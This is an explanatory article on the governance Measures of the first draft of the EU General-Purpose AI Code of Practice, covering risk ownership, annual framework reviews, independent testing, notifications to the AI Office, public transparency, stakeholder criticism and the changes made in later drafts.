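# Governance measures in the first draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (November 2024)

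## What the first draft was and how it was consulted on

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, sets out the duties of these companies (called "providers" in the Act) in broad terms, and the Code adds the practical detail. The European Commission published a first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024 and the final version on 10 July 2025.

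The last eight of the first draft's 22 Measures concern governance, meaning how a company organises itself to deal with the most serious risks from its models. They cover, for example, which executives and directors are responsible for those risks, and what the company must tell the AI Office, the regulator inside the European Commission, when a model causes serious harm.

### What the AI Act requires

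The Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Under Article 53, providers of any such model must document it and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties, because lawmakers judged that the most capable models could cause harm across the whole Union, for instance to public health or security. The law presumes that a model is in this upper tier if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that computers perform. Only a handful of models met that threshold in late 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Laura Caroli's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

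Article 55(1) contains the four extra duties. A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- (a) evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- (b) assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- (c) keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay";
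- (d) protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55(1) does not mention boards of directors or annual reviews. The closest support is in Recital 114, which gives "risk-management policies, such as accountability and governance processes" as an example of how providers might keep systemic risk in check. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties on their own. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) cites Article 55(1) and Recital 114 together as the basis for three of its eight governance Measures. A company could therefore object that the binding text does not mention boards. The drafters could reasonably reply that a large company would struggle to "assess and mitigate" anything for long without making somebody responsible for it.

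The AI Act is part of EU product safety law, where lawmakers normally leave such detail to harmonised standards. The Commission mandates European standards bodies, whose experts come mostly from industry, to turn the legal requirements into operational rules. A company that follows those rules is presumed to comply with the law. As CSIS explained, that route was too slow for general-purpose models. The duties were due to apply twelve months after the Act came into force. AI safety was a young field, and risk management systems were not yet common practice among developers, so there was little to standardise. In Article 56, lawmakers instead chose a code that providers, independent experts and civil society would draw up with the AI Office, for use until harmonised standards exist.

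Signing the Code is weaker evidence of compliance with the Act than meeting a harmonised standard would be. The drafters wrote in the preamble that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" and that a gap in the Code does not excuse a provider from dealing with an emerging systemic risk. Providers may also decline to sign and show compliance in some other way. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty than companies that don't sign. Article 56 also lets the Commission formally approve a code and give it general validity across the Union. CSIS expected this to work much like a presumption of conformity, although the law reserves that term for harmonised standards.

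### Who wrote the governance part

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Working Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Working Group 2 covered the identification and assessment of systemic risk, and Working Group 3, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered technical safeguards. Working Group 4 covered governance. Its chair was Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, and its vice-chairs were Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute.

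Their share of the text was Measures 15 to 22:

| Measure | Subject | Sub-Measures | Boxes of open questions | Main legal basis cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Ownership of systemic risk | 2 | 1 | Article 55(1), Recital 114 |
| 16 | Review of the provider's own framework | 1 | 1 | Article 55(1), Recital 114 |
| 17 | Assessment by independent experts | 2 | 3 | Article 55(1), Recital 114 |
| 18 | Serious incident reporting | 2 | 2 | Article 55(1)(c) |
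| 19 | Whistleblowing protections | 1 | 1 | Article 87 |
| 20 | Notifications to the AI Office | 4 | 3 | Article 52(1) |
| 21 | Documentation | 0 | 1 | Article 53(1)(a) |
| 22 | Public transparency | 0 | 1 | None |

The draft sets out commitments at three levels. Measures are the most general, Sub-Measures are more specific, and key performance indicators (KPIs) are the evidence that a company has done what a Sub-Measure requires. In Measure 16, for example, Signatories (the providers that agree to follow the Code) commit to assess their Safety and Security Framework (SSF), a written policy for managing systemic risk across their models. Sub-Measure 16.1 requires them to do this every year, document the assessment and submit it to their board. The AI Office would use a KPI to judge whether the assessment was satisfactory, but the draft has no KPIs for Measure 16 or any other governance measure.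 The governance part, drafted by Working Group 4, contains twelve Sub-Measures and thirteen boxes of open questions.

Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 shared the opening part of the rules on systemic risk, which includes Measure 7 on the SSF.

The drafters described the text as "light in detail" and said the KPIs were missing for lack of time, not because they had decided against them. They had yet to write a section on how to review and update the Code, and they warned that Measures might still be added, removed or changed. They had also assumed that only a small number of models and providers would fall into the systemic-risk tier. If that proved wrong, they expected to make substantial changes, perhaps adding tiers so that the heaviest demands fell on the riskiest models. This assumption mattered for the governance measures because board oversight is a modest requirement for a few very large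 companies but may not be for dozens of firms of all sizes.

### Two weeks for comments

Before the first draft was published, a public call for input drew nearly 430 submissions by its close on 18 September 2024. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September, and model providers had a separate workshop on 23 October.

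The European Commission's press release *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) set out a short timetable. The working groups would discuss the draft from 18 to 21 November, the plenary would meet on 22 November, and comments were due by 28 November. Only participants and observers in the plenary could comment, through an online survey. The survey received 354 responses, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

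The AI Office promised to keep the responses confidential, but some respondents published their own. One of these, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) by ACT | The App Association, a trade association that represents small software companies, shows how the form worked. For every Measure and Sub-Measure, respondents chose one of four ratings: remove it entirely, edit it substantially, edit it lightly, or leave it roughly as it is. Three text boxes followed, for explaining the rating, suggesting improvements and proposing a KPI to add. Each organisation could submit only one response, so its representatives in different working groups had to agree on it.

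These boxes held 2,000 characters for transparency and copyright but only 500 for governance, with a longer box for general remarks at the end. The limit cut off ACT's comment on the annual assessment of the SSF mid-sentence. The form also had twenty places to propose a KPI for the governance part, one for each Measure and Sub-Measure, and ACT left them all blank. ACT is only one respondent, and most of its members do not build models of this size. But the drafters were relying on this survey to help supply the KPIs they had not had time to write, and 500 characters gave respondents little room to design a compliance test.

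### First verdicts

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, strongly criticised the process. In *AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2024), published on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, it objected that stakeholders had only ten working days (two calendar weeks) to comment. It also objected that developers of general-purpose models made up just 4% of participants, although they know the technology best and would have to apply the code. It argued that the draft put trade secrets at risk and revived ideas that lawmakers had rejected while negotiating the Act, including compulsory external assessment. The association wanted the AI Board, which represents the member states, and members of the European Parliament to intervene.

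The 4% figure for providers is accurate. CSIS gave the same number for the September plenary, along with 21% for the rest of industry and more than two-thirds for academics and individual experts. But the figure is weaker evidence of exclusion than it looks, because headcount did not decide the text and providers had separate workshops with the AI Office. Caroli expected the "true, unfiltered interactions" to take place in those workshops, possibly reducing everyone else's influence.

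CCIA had the stronger argument about time. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) appeared three weeks after the comment deadline. In it, the drafters acknowledge that the short interval led them to concentrate on clarifications, essential details and proportionality, and that they might not yet have got to the passages they left unchanged. Someone who had objected to a governance Measure therefore could not tell from the second draft whether the drafters had considered and rejected the objection. CCIA Europe, the association's Brussels office, said in a press release on the day of publication, *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), that members of the European Parliament had widely echoed its concerns about the process, but it named none of them.

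CSIS found the first draft "balanced" between managing risk and leaving room for innovation, but noted that it was far from a detailed framework. Caroli predicted that civil society groups would push for stricter measures and that providers would call many of them unworkable. ACT called the draft a valuable step and thought the Measures on systemic risk would probably raise safety standards generally. But it feared that the cost of compliance would discourage innovation, especially in small companies.

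Two Americans from outside the drafting process, Miles Brundage and Dean Ball, wrote a useful early assessment, *On the EU AI Code of Practice*. Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI, and Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center. They praised the drafters for raising many of the most important questions in AI governance and for admitting what they did not know. They also found many places where the draft "merely gestures at answers" or offers none. They doubted that the drafters could settle some of these questions, such as what makes a good model evaluation, by the April 2025 target, and proposed updating the Code regularly, perhaps every year.

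Brundage and Ball's other main criticism was that the list of systemic risks was too broad. Besides cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, the drafters had invited providers to consider large-scale negative effects on "human agency" or on "society as a whole", and they asked how anyone would measure those. Working Group 2 was responsible for the list, but its breadth also affects Working Group 4's work. An executive can take responsibility for keeping a model from helping to build a weapon, because there are tests for that, but it is much less clear what it would mean to take responsibility for the risk to human agency.

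### From draft to enforcement

The AI Office published the second draft on 19 December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the date set in the Act and three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

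Those duties carried no penalties for a year, until the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand information, get access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. A briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. More than 30 companies received one, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

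In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also described an open letter in which three civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament called for full enforcement of the Act and the Code. They complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open as early as that month.

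## Who is responsible inside the company

A company that signed the first draft would have had to write a general policy on systemic risk, apply it to each model, put people in charge, and check every year that the policy works. The governance Measures cover only the last two tasks, but these depend on the first two, which give executives and directors something definite to be responsible for.

### Writing the framework

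Under Measure 7, Signatories commit to adopt, implement and make available an SSF. Its depth should match the severity of the risks the company expects. The European Commission's first draft spreads the required contents over several later Measures:

- **Risks (Measure 8).** The systemic risks relevant to the company's models, drawn from a list of six that runs from cyberattacks to large-scale discrimination. Companies may add others.
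- **Analysis (Measure 9).** How each risk could come about and how likely it is, with indicators that show a model is becoming dangerous. The company sorts dangers into tiers of severity, at least one of which must be intolerable without safeguards. It also estimates when it will build a model that triggers the indicators.
- **Evidence (Measure 10).** How the company gathers evidence, from literature reviews to tests of the model itself.
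- **Safeguards (Measure 12).** Which protections apply at each indicator or tier, what their limits are, and where no adequate protection exists yet.
- **Decisions (Measure 14).** When the company will stop developing or releasing a model, when it may resume, and what part outsiders play.

Under Measure 11, the company updates its Safety and Security Framework before a training run, gathers evidence at milestones during training, and repeats the risk assessment at least every six months after release.

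Suppose a provider called Tarn is worried about cyberattacks. Its staff choose 100 hacking exercises as their indicator and decide that a model able to solve 50 of them would be intolerable without safeguards. They expect to have such a model within a year. Tarn's SSF requires the model to have filters that block requests for help with attacks, and Tarn promises not to release it if testers can still get past them.

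ACT supported putting such practices in an SSF and suggested a template for small companies; the second draft has an optional outline. But ACT wanted safeguards to be based on the "foreseeable and reasonably likely harms" of a model's intended uses. That test would leave out much of what the SSF is meant to cover, because no company intends its model to help someone build a chemical weapon, and the drafters specifically wanted stricter rules for uncertain risks of severe harm.

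### Deciding whether to release a model

For each model, the company also writes a Safety and Security Report (SSR) and must base any decision to develop or release the model on it. The report gives the results of the risk assessment with and without safeguards, how well the safety and security protections worked, and any cost-benefit analysis behind a decision to go ahead. It must describe the methods in enough scientific detail for an independent reader to assess them. An internal review of the results is enough at lower tiers of severity, but higher tiers need an external one.

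ACT wanted to delete the requirement for scientific detail, calling it an "untenable" burden. Without that detail, a reader would have to trust the company's test scores. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final text by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025), requires more detail, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Small companies may give less detail.

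Brundage and Ball would have dropped the SSR because they thought a second set of documents would cause confusion and duplication. They preferred that companies update their SSFs with what they learned from real-world experience. Their concern about timing was reasonable, since "appropriate decision points" is vague. But they described the SSR mainly as a comparison of experience with the framework, while Measure 13 also requires companies to have it ready before the decision it supports. Separate documents also make it easier to notice if Tarn raises its limit to 70 exercises after its model solves 60. The drafters kept both documents and renamed the SSR the "Model Report" to stress that it concerns a single model.

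If testers get past Tarn's filters, the company's own stopping conditions (Sub-Measure 14.1) prevent it from releasing the model. Under Sub-Measure 14.2, Tarn can then either build better safeguards or present a cost-benefit analysis, arguing for instance that the model would help defenders repair software more than it would help attackers break in.

The cost-benefit route is the weakest part of the procedure, because the company does the calculation, chooses which benefits count and has a financial interest in the answer. The draft calls for rigour appropriate to the severity of the risk, but does not specify whether profit counts as a benefit. The route is also hard to reconcile with Measure 12, under which safeguards should at least be designed to keep risk below an intolerable level. Still, it has some merit, because a rule based only on risks could block a model that made people safer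 overall.

The European Commission's second draft removes this route. A company that has stopped must add safeguards and show that the risk is below the unacceptable level, although the drafters still encouraged it to consider a model's benefits. The drafters did not list the removal among their major changes. Under the final Code, too, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The company still sets the criteria for "acceptable" itself, but it must justify them and leave a safety margin.

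ACT objected to all of Measure 14, arguing that no company can list every reason for stopping "unless they can predict the future", and that risk assessments would cover the matter anyway. ACT is right that the list can't be complete, but an incomplete list is still useful because a limit that Tarn sets before it sees the test results is harder to relax when a launch date is close. The drafters responded to the objection in the second draft by adding that companies may also use other conditions.

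ACT's other complaint was about Sub-Measure 14.3, which requires the SSF to state when decisions "will have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. ACT took this to imply that companies would need the regulator's permission, and found no basis for that in the Act. The sub-measure does not require permission, since a company could presumably state that it will never involve external actors, but the use of "when" rather than "whether" made it easy to misread. The second draft states that companies do not have to involve outsiders and need only be open about whether they do.

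The word "deployment" was a smaller problem. The ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), from a professional society of computer scientists, pointed out that a "deployer" in the Act is someone who uses AI, often a customer of the provider. The committee preferred "release". The final Code refers instead to making a model available on the market and using it, which makes it clearer whose decision is meant.

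### Executives and the board

Measure 15 commits Signatories to "adequate ownership regarding systemic risk at all organizational levels", where ownership means being answerable for the risk. Under Sub-Measure 15.1, the company gives its executives responsibility and resources for addressing systemic risks. Under Sub-Measure 15.2, it does the same for oversight by the board, "such as by establishing a risk committee".

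The draft Code contains little more on this subject. It does not specify an office, such as a chief risk officer. It sets no minimum budget or headcount, so a company could claim that a single analyst counts as "resources". It also does not require the responsible executive to be independent of the people who build the models, so a company could appoint its head of research, whose bonus may depend on releasing the model.

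The board risk committee attracted more attention than these gaps did, although the draft mentions it only as an example. CSIS described it as a requirement. ACT also overstated the text when it protested that the Code "should not prescribe" such committees, which it thought especially burdensome for small companies, and asked the drafters to remove the reference. ACT made a better argument when the drafters asked whether to add more examples. It replied that examples would become de facto one-size-fits-all steps. This is plausible, because a cautious lawyer will recommend following the example if a rule has only one and no KPI.

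Whether a committee is a good idea depends on the company, and a board of five would gain little from one. A few directors with time and some technical knowledge can read a long SSR and question the staff who wrote it, which a full board with a crowded agenda probably won't do. But the other directors may then leave systemic risk to the committee. The full board is also likely to want the final say on delaying an important model, because a delay can affect the whole company's finances.

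Choosing between one responsible executive and several is harder. If there is only one, it is clear who is accountable. But if that person runs research, they are checking their own work, and if they run only a risk department, more powerful colleagues can overrule them. Sharing the job among several executives keeps responsibility with the people whose decisions create the risk, though each may assume another is dealing with it.

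The second draft of the Code adopted the Three Lines model, a standard way to divide responsibility for risk within a company, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Managers who run the business are responsible for the risks they create. A separate risk function supports and challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. At Tarn, the head of research would be responsible for the cyber risk, a chief risk officer would question the test results, and an auditor would tell the directors whether both had done their jobs. The model suits large companies better than small ones, which may not have enough senior people to fill three separate roles.

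It also helps to spot an arrangement that exists only on paper. Under the first draft, the AI Office would have had little evidence beyond the company's own description. Better evidence would be whether the risk officer has ever delayed a release, and whether directors see the full test results before a launch or only a short summary afterwards. One of the second draft's KPIs addresses what directors see, requiring that they have access to at least everything the company documents for the regulator.

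Civil society groups that published their comments said little about responsibility inside the company. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights organisation in Brussels, wrote at length about the list of risks, documentation and open-source models, but neither it nor the ACM committee discussed Measures 15 and 16. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) included periodic independent assessments in its summary of recommendations, but no duties for executives or boards. Most responses were confidential, however, and some must have gone further, because the drafters credited "stakeholder suggestions for robust oversight measures" when they added internal audit to the second draft.

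### The yearly review

Measure 16 covers whether the SSF is good enough for the risks (adequacy) and whether the company follows it (adherence). The yearly assessment under Sub-Measure 16.1 examines both in light of the company's planned activities.

Suppose Tarn had set its limit at 95 exercises instead of 50. Its new model solves 90, so Tarn would release it without filters, even though it can carry out most of the attacks in the test. A review of adherence would find no problem, because the staff ran every test on schedule and the directors received every report. Only a review of adequacy would show that the limit was too high. A company can also have a strict framework but fail to adhere to it, for example by skipping a test to meet a deadline.

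Adherence to the Safety and Security Framework (SSF) is fairly easy to check because the SSF itself is the standard. Its adequacy has to be judged against a separate standard, which the first draft did not provide. The drafters asked in their open questions how to define adequacy and what the assessment should cover. They had also left the severity tiers undecided, so a reviewer could not easily have proved that 95 was too high.

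The draft did not specify who should review the Safety and Security Framework (SSF), so the team that wrote it could assess its own work. The board had to receive the result but did not have to approve the assessment or fix anything. ACT treated Sub-Measure 16.1 as requiring independent audits, which it said small companies might be unable to afford, but the Sub-Measure does not require them. The draft's numbering may have contributed to this misreading, because Sub-Measure 12.4 refers readers to Measure 17, on independent experts, for the review of the SSF as a whole.

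### Lighter duties for small companies

The drafters promised "simplified ways of compliance" for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and start-ups where appropriate. They had not worked these out for governance, and asked whether the duties in Measure 15 should depend on a company's size.

The trade associations disagreed. ACT wanted lighter duties throughout. In response to a survey question about how to adapt the board-level Sub-Measure to company size, ACT said the drafters should remove the Sub-Measure entirely. CCIA argued on its policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, that lawmakers had already rejected different treatment for smaller companies, because the Act is meant to make models safe "across the board". Many of CCIA's members are large companies that would gain nothing from an exemption for small rivals, but its safety argument still applies, because a model that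 helps people attack a power grid is just as dangerous when a start-up builds it.

However, CCIA's legal claim was too broad, because Article 56(5) of the Act requires KPIs and reporting commitments in a code to reflect differences in size and capacity. CDT Europe also welcomed the drafters' approach, since heavy burdens on small competitors and open research could leave only a few large firms in the field.

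The first draft promises simpler compliance for small companies, but the same recital says that detailed risk assessment matters most where a provider "lacks relevant expertise". A start-up with a very capable model and no safety team would fit both descriptions. The sensible solution is to simplify the organisational requirements but keep the safety requirements, so that a firm of forty people can do without a board committee but still has to run the same tests on its model as any other provider.

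### From the second draft to the final Code

The second draft filled most of the gaps in Measure 15, largely through key performance indicators. Larger companies would appoint a chief risk officer or equivalent with enough staff, give part of the board responsibility for oversight, and have an internal audit function report directly to it. In an SME, one executive and some of the directors would be enough. Because companies divide executive and supervisory roles differently, the draft also replaced "board" with "management body", a term from the EU's Digital Services Act that covers both top executives and the directors who supervise them.

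Samwald and colleagues kept this approach in the final Code but dropped the KPIs. Measure 8.1 requires companies to define responsibilities "across all levels of the organisation" and lists five of them:

1. "the management body in its supervisory function or another suitable independent body";
2. the executives in that management body;
3. "relevant operational teams";
4. staff who provide assurance from inside, such as internal auditors, where the company has them;
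5. outside firms that do the same, such as third-party auditors, where it uses them.

Companies divide four kinds of responsibility among these levels in whatever way suits their structure. Under the Code, a company that follows the pattern below, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met the Measure.

| Responsibility | Usual holder | Simpler version for small companies |
|---|---|---|
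| Oversight | A board committee or suitable independent body | One member of the supervisory body |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products, with duties passed down to their managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit function and outside help as appropriate | Periodic review by the supervisory body |

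ACT was partly right about the committee. It is still optional, but it is now part of the safest way to comply, and only smaller companies, including small mid-caps (firms somewhat larger than SMEs), can replace it with a single director. The independence rule in the third row is a bigger change. Tarn's head of research can own the cyber risk but can't also monitor how the company handles it. The Code does not repeat that condition in its simpler version for small companies.

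Measure 8.2 has the management body oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because the chips needed for safety tests are also in demand for training and for serving paying customers. The draft sets no minimum amounts and requires only that resources be appropriate to the risks.

The review changed twice. In the second draft, companies would assess whether their framework was adequate every six months, and whether they had adhered to it six months after a model's release. They would also check whether it would still suit the models planned for the next nine months. One proposed KPI was that the assessments "yield a positive result", which would have rewarded companies for assessing themselves favourably. Another was a comparison of a company's framework with those of providers with similar risks. This could have shown that Tarn's limit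 of 95 was lax, if its competitors' limits were stricter.

The final Code returned to a yearly cycle, counted from a model's release. A company must review its framework sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it has suffered or will suffer, for example after a serious incident. A framework is now adequate if its processes suit the risks from the company's models, both as they are and as the company expects to develop and use them over the next twelve months. To assess adherence, the company records each breach and the reason for it, and draws up a plan if it sees a risk of more. The Measure on reviews no longer requires the company to present the review to the board. Instead, whoever is responsible for assurance under Measure 8.1 is supposed to tell directors whether the system is adequate.

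## What the AI Office, outside experts and the public are to be shown

The arrangements described so far depend on the company's staff and board members, many of whom will want a launch to go ahead. Measures 17 and 20 to 22 of the European Commission's first draft let outsiders check the company's work. The AI Office would see the most, and would learn of a new model before the company trained it.

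### Notice before training

Sub-Measure 20.1 has a company estimate, before it starts a training run, how much computation the run will use. The company notifies the AI Office if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for the systemic-risk tier.

Companies can estimate this well in advance because the total depends mainly on two numbers that they choose themselves. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives the usual approximation:

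training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose Tarn, the provider from the earlier examples, plans a model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 2.4 times the threshold, so Tarn would have to notify the AI Office before training.

Article 52(1) of the Act separately requires notice "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Tarn's model would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, less than halfway through training. But Tarn knows from its plan that this will happen, so the two weeks arguably start when it settles the plan. If it settles the plan on 1 March and starts training on 5 March, the Act gives it until 15 March, but the draft only until 5 March. If training starts in June instead, the Act's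 deadline comes first and the draft can't extend it.

Article 52(1) gives companies a two-week deadline for notifying the EU, and the draft contains no waiting period before large training runs. The technology news site The Decoder wrongly reported in *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* that companies would have to notify the EU two weeks before training.

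Early notice gives officials time to read the company's Safety and Security Framework (SSF) and decide which risks to ask about, but it does not give them a veto. A company can also avoid giving early notice fairly easily, because the draft has no rule on revising an estimate. Tarn could plan for 4 trillion tokens, or 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and then keep training. Article 52(1) would still apply once Tarn knew the model would cross the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model it has not been notified of, but by then training would be well under way.

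Because the threshold can change, the drafters also asked how to make it clear when a company should notify the AI Office of a model that meets new criteria.

### What the AI Office receives

Tarn would next give the AI Office access to the latest version of its SSF (Sub-Measure 20.2). Before seeing any results, officials could see that Tarn considers the risk intolerable without safeguards once a model solves 50 hacking exercises. But if Tarn later raised the limit to 70 and replaced the file, officials who had not kept the old version might never notice.

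Tarn would also send each Safety and Security Report (SSR) before the decision it concerns, in particular before putting a new model on the market (Sub-Measure 20.3). This is probably the most valuable of the notifications, because officials could raise a problem while Tarn still had time to fix it. However, the draft sets no minimum interval between the report and the decision, so Tarn could send a long report in the evening and launch the next morning without waiting for a reply.

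Sub-Measure 13.8 requires any SSR that a company shares with the AI Office to be the one it uses for its own decision. Otherwise Tarn could tell its directors that testers got past the filters in two hours and give the regulator a separate, reassuring report. ACT called the rule "completely unnecessary" and wanted it deleted. It argued that companies should never have to give internal decision-making information to a government body, especially one that enforces the law against them.

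ACT's objection overstates the rule's scope, which covers one report and not the emails, minutes or legal advice around it. But staff who know that a regulator will read their report may write it more cautiously and save their doubts for a meeting. Tarn would still comply fully, because its directors and the AI Office would have the same bland SSR. The requirement for scientific detail, which ACT also wanted to delete, is the best protection against this, because test results are harder to soften than prose.

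Sub-Measure 20.4 covers dangers that emerge between reports. A company must notify the AI Office if it has "strong reason to believe substantial systemic risk might materialise". Suppose somebody publishes a way to defeat Tarn's filters months after launch. Tarn's last SSR is now out of date, but there is no serious incident to report because nobody has used the method in an attack yet. The AI Office would still want to know straight away.

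The drafters asked what counts as a strong reason. ACT replied that there was no consensus on this, and that the duty would cause confusion, raise costs and lead companies to over-report, distracting the AI Office from its other work. It wanted this Sub-Measure deleted as well. The wording is hard to apply because it requires strong evidence of something that only "might" happen. A company could also avoid the duty by never writing down that its reasons were strong. But the drafters could have fixed much of this with a few examples, such as the failure of a major safeguard.

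Measure 21 requires companies to keep evidence that they comply with the Code and the Act, and to share it when the AI Office asks. The evidence includes the SSFs and SSRs, the information behind a model's classification, and anything else the company collected while assessing risks. These risk assessment records could be very useful. If Tarn reports that its model solved only 40 exercises, they might show that its staff gave the model too little time or the wrong tools.

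The draft does not specify how long companies must keep these records or in what form, so a company could comply by keeping an archive that nobody can search. The drafters asked what a standard template might look like. ACT liked the idea because it would save small companies money. A template would also help officials notice what was missing.

### Testing by independent experts

A company's records can only show officials what the company looked for, so under Measure 17 Signatories commit to enable "meaningful independent expert risk and mitigation assessment" throughout a model's life, "as appropriate" and especially where the risks are most severe. The experts might test the model, examine the company's evidence or review its Safety and Security Framework (SSF) and Safety and Security Report (SSR).

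Sub-Measure 17.1 is worded more firmly. Before deployment, Signatories "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing", for example by the AI Office and suitable outside evaluators. It does not include the phrase "as appropriate", which reappears in Sub-Measure 17.2 on testing after release.

This difference matters for CCIA's complaint that the drafters had revived mandatory third-party assessment. On its blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, CCIA said that lawmakers had rejected the idea because providers should decide whether and when to involve third parties. The text of 17.1 largely supports CCIA's reading. It contains a promise to ensure "sufficient" testing, and a company that took this to mean no testing of a fairly safe model, as some might argue, would be straining the wording. The Act leaves providers more choice. Its Recital 114, which The Decoder compared with the draft,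 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

The Code is voluntary and only Signatories would have to follow Measure 17.1, so "mandatory" is still too strong. According to The Decoder, the tests could gain the force of law if the Commission approved the Code for the whole Union. The drafters seem undecided about whether every model needs assessment before deployment, since in the open questions under Measure 17 they asked when it would be appropriate and when it might be "counterproductive or unnecessary".

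Other trade associations wanted to leave the decision to companies. BSA (2024), which represents software makers such as Microsoft and Adobe, asked for risk assessments and audits to be voluntary, proportionate and in line with industry practice. Risk assessments cannot be voluntary, because Article 55(1)(b) of the Act requires them, but the Act does not clearly require outside audits.

ACT took a more moderate position, accepting that independent assessment may be necessary for higher-risk uses, and sometimes even during training. But it wanted the Code to state that signing does not oblige a company to commission audits, which small firms may be unable to afford. It also expected the draft to create "a new compliance market" for auditors.

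At the time, the market for third-party assessments hardly existed. CCIA argued that very few third parties could carry them out in time. The Decoder questioned whether the AI Office had the expertise, and noted that evaluators would learn a lot about a company's technology and have to keep it secret. The drafters acknowledged the "current immaturity of the industry" in their own questions. If only a handful of firms can test the most capable models and several companies launch in the same month, some will have to wait or accept a hurried test. This is a good argument for an exception when no evaluator is available, but a weaker one for leaving the choice entirely to companies, since evaluators have little reason to hire and train staff if nobody has to use them.

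Unlike the trade associations, CAIDP wanted periodic independent assessments by accredited evaluators with no conflicts of interest. Its proposal addresses an obvious way to satisfy 17.1 in form only. Tarn could, for example, hire a friendly consultant for two days and let them test only the filtered version that customers use. Accreditation would make this harder, but at first it would also shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Conflicts of interest would be hard to remove as long as companies choose and pay their own testers, because a tester who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

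For testing after release, Sub-Measure 17.2 suggests giving independent researchers enough access and resources to study a model, and assurances that the company will not retaliate against legitimate research. Testing a model's safeguards can break its terms of use, and researchers who do this risk losing their accounts or being sued. The drafters asked when a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish such research, would be appropriate. CAIDP supported safe harbors with suitable safeguards.

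### What the public can read

Measure 22 involves the most disclosure, because it commits Signatories to publish their SSFs and SSRs. They may remove information whose publication would substantially increase systemic risk, as well as sensitive commercial information if the harm from revealing it would be out of proportion to the benefit for society.

Article 78 of the Act obliges the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, and Measure 22 allows companies to redact what they publish. CCIA therefore exaggerated, at least for these Measures, when it warned that the draft lacked safeguards for trade secrets and could force companies to share their "secret recipe" with competitors and the public. But its members had some reason to worry, because Measure 22 would require a company to publish a trade secret if the benefit to society were large enough.

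Because the company would do the weighing in practice, it is more likely to redact too much than too little. Tarn could publish its SSR with every test result blacked out and cite security. Brundage and Ball saw this danger in the draft's general transparency rules. They wanted a clearer process for redactions and wanted the AI Office to publish how often it allowed them and why. Their proposals would suit Measure 22 well, because the AI Office would have the full SSR and could compare it with the published version.

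Brundage and Ball also supported publishing SSFs. They criticised the draft for not requiring companies to disclose their security standards too, since disclosure might encourage competitors to improve their own. They seem to have overlooked that the SSF must describe the company's security measures, so Measure 22 would already make these public unless the company redacted them.

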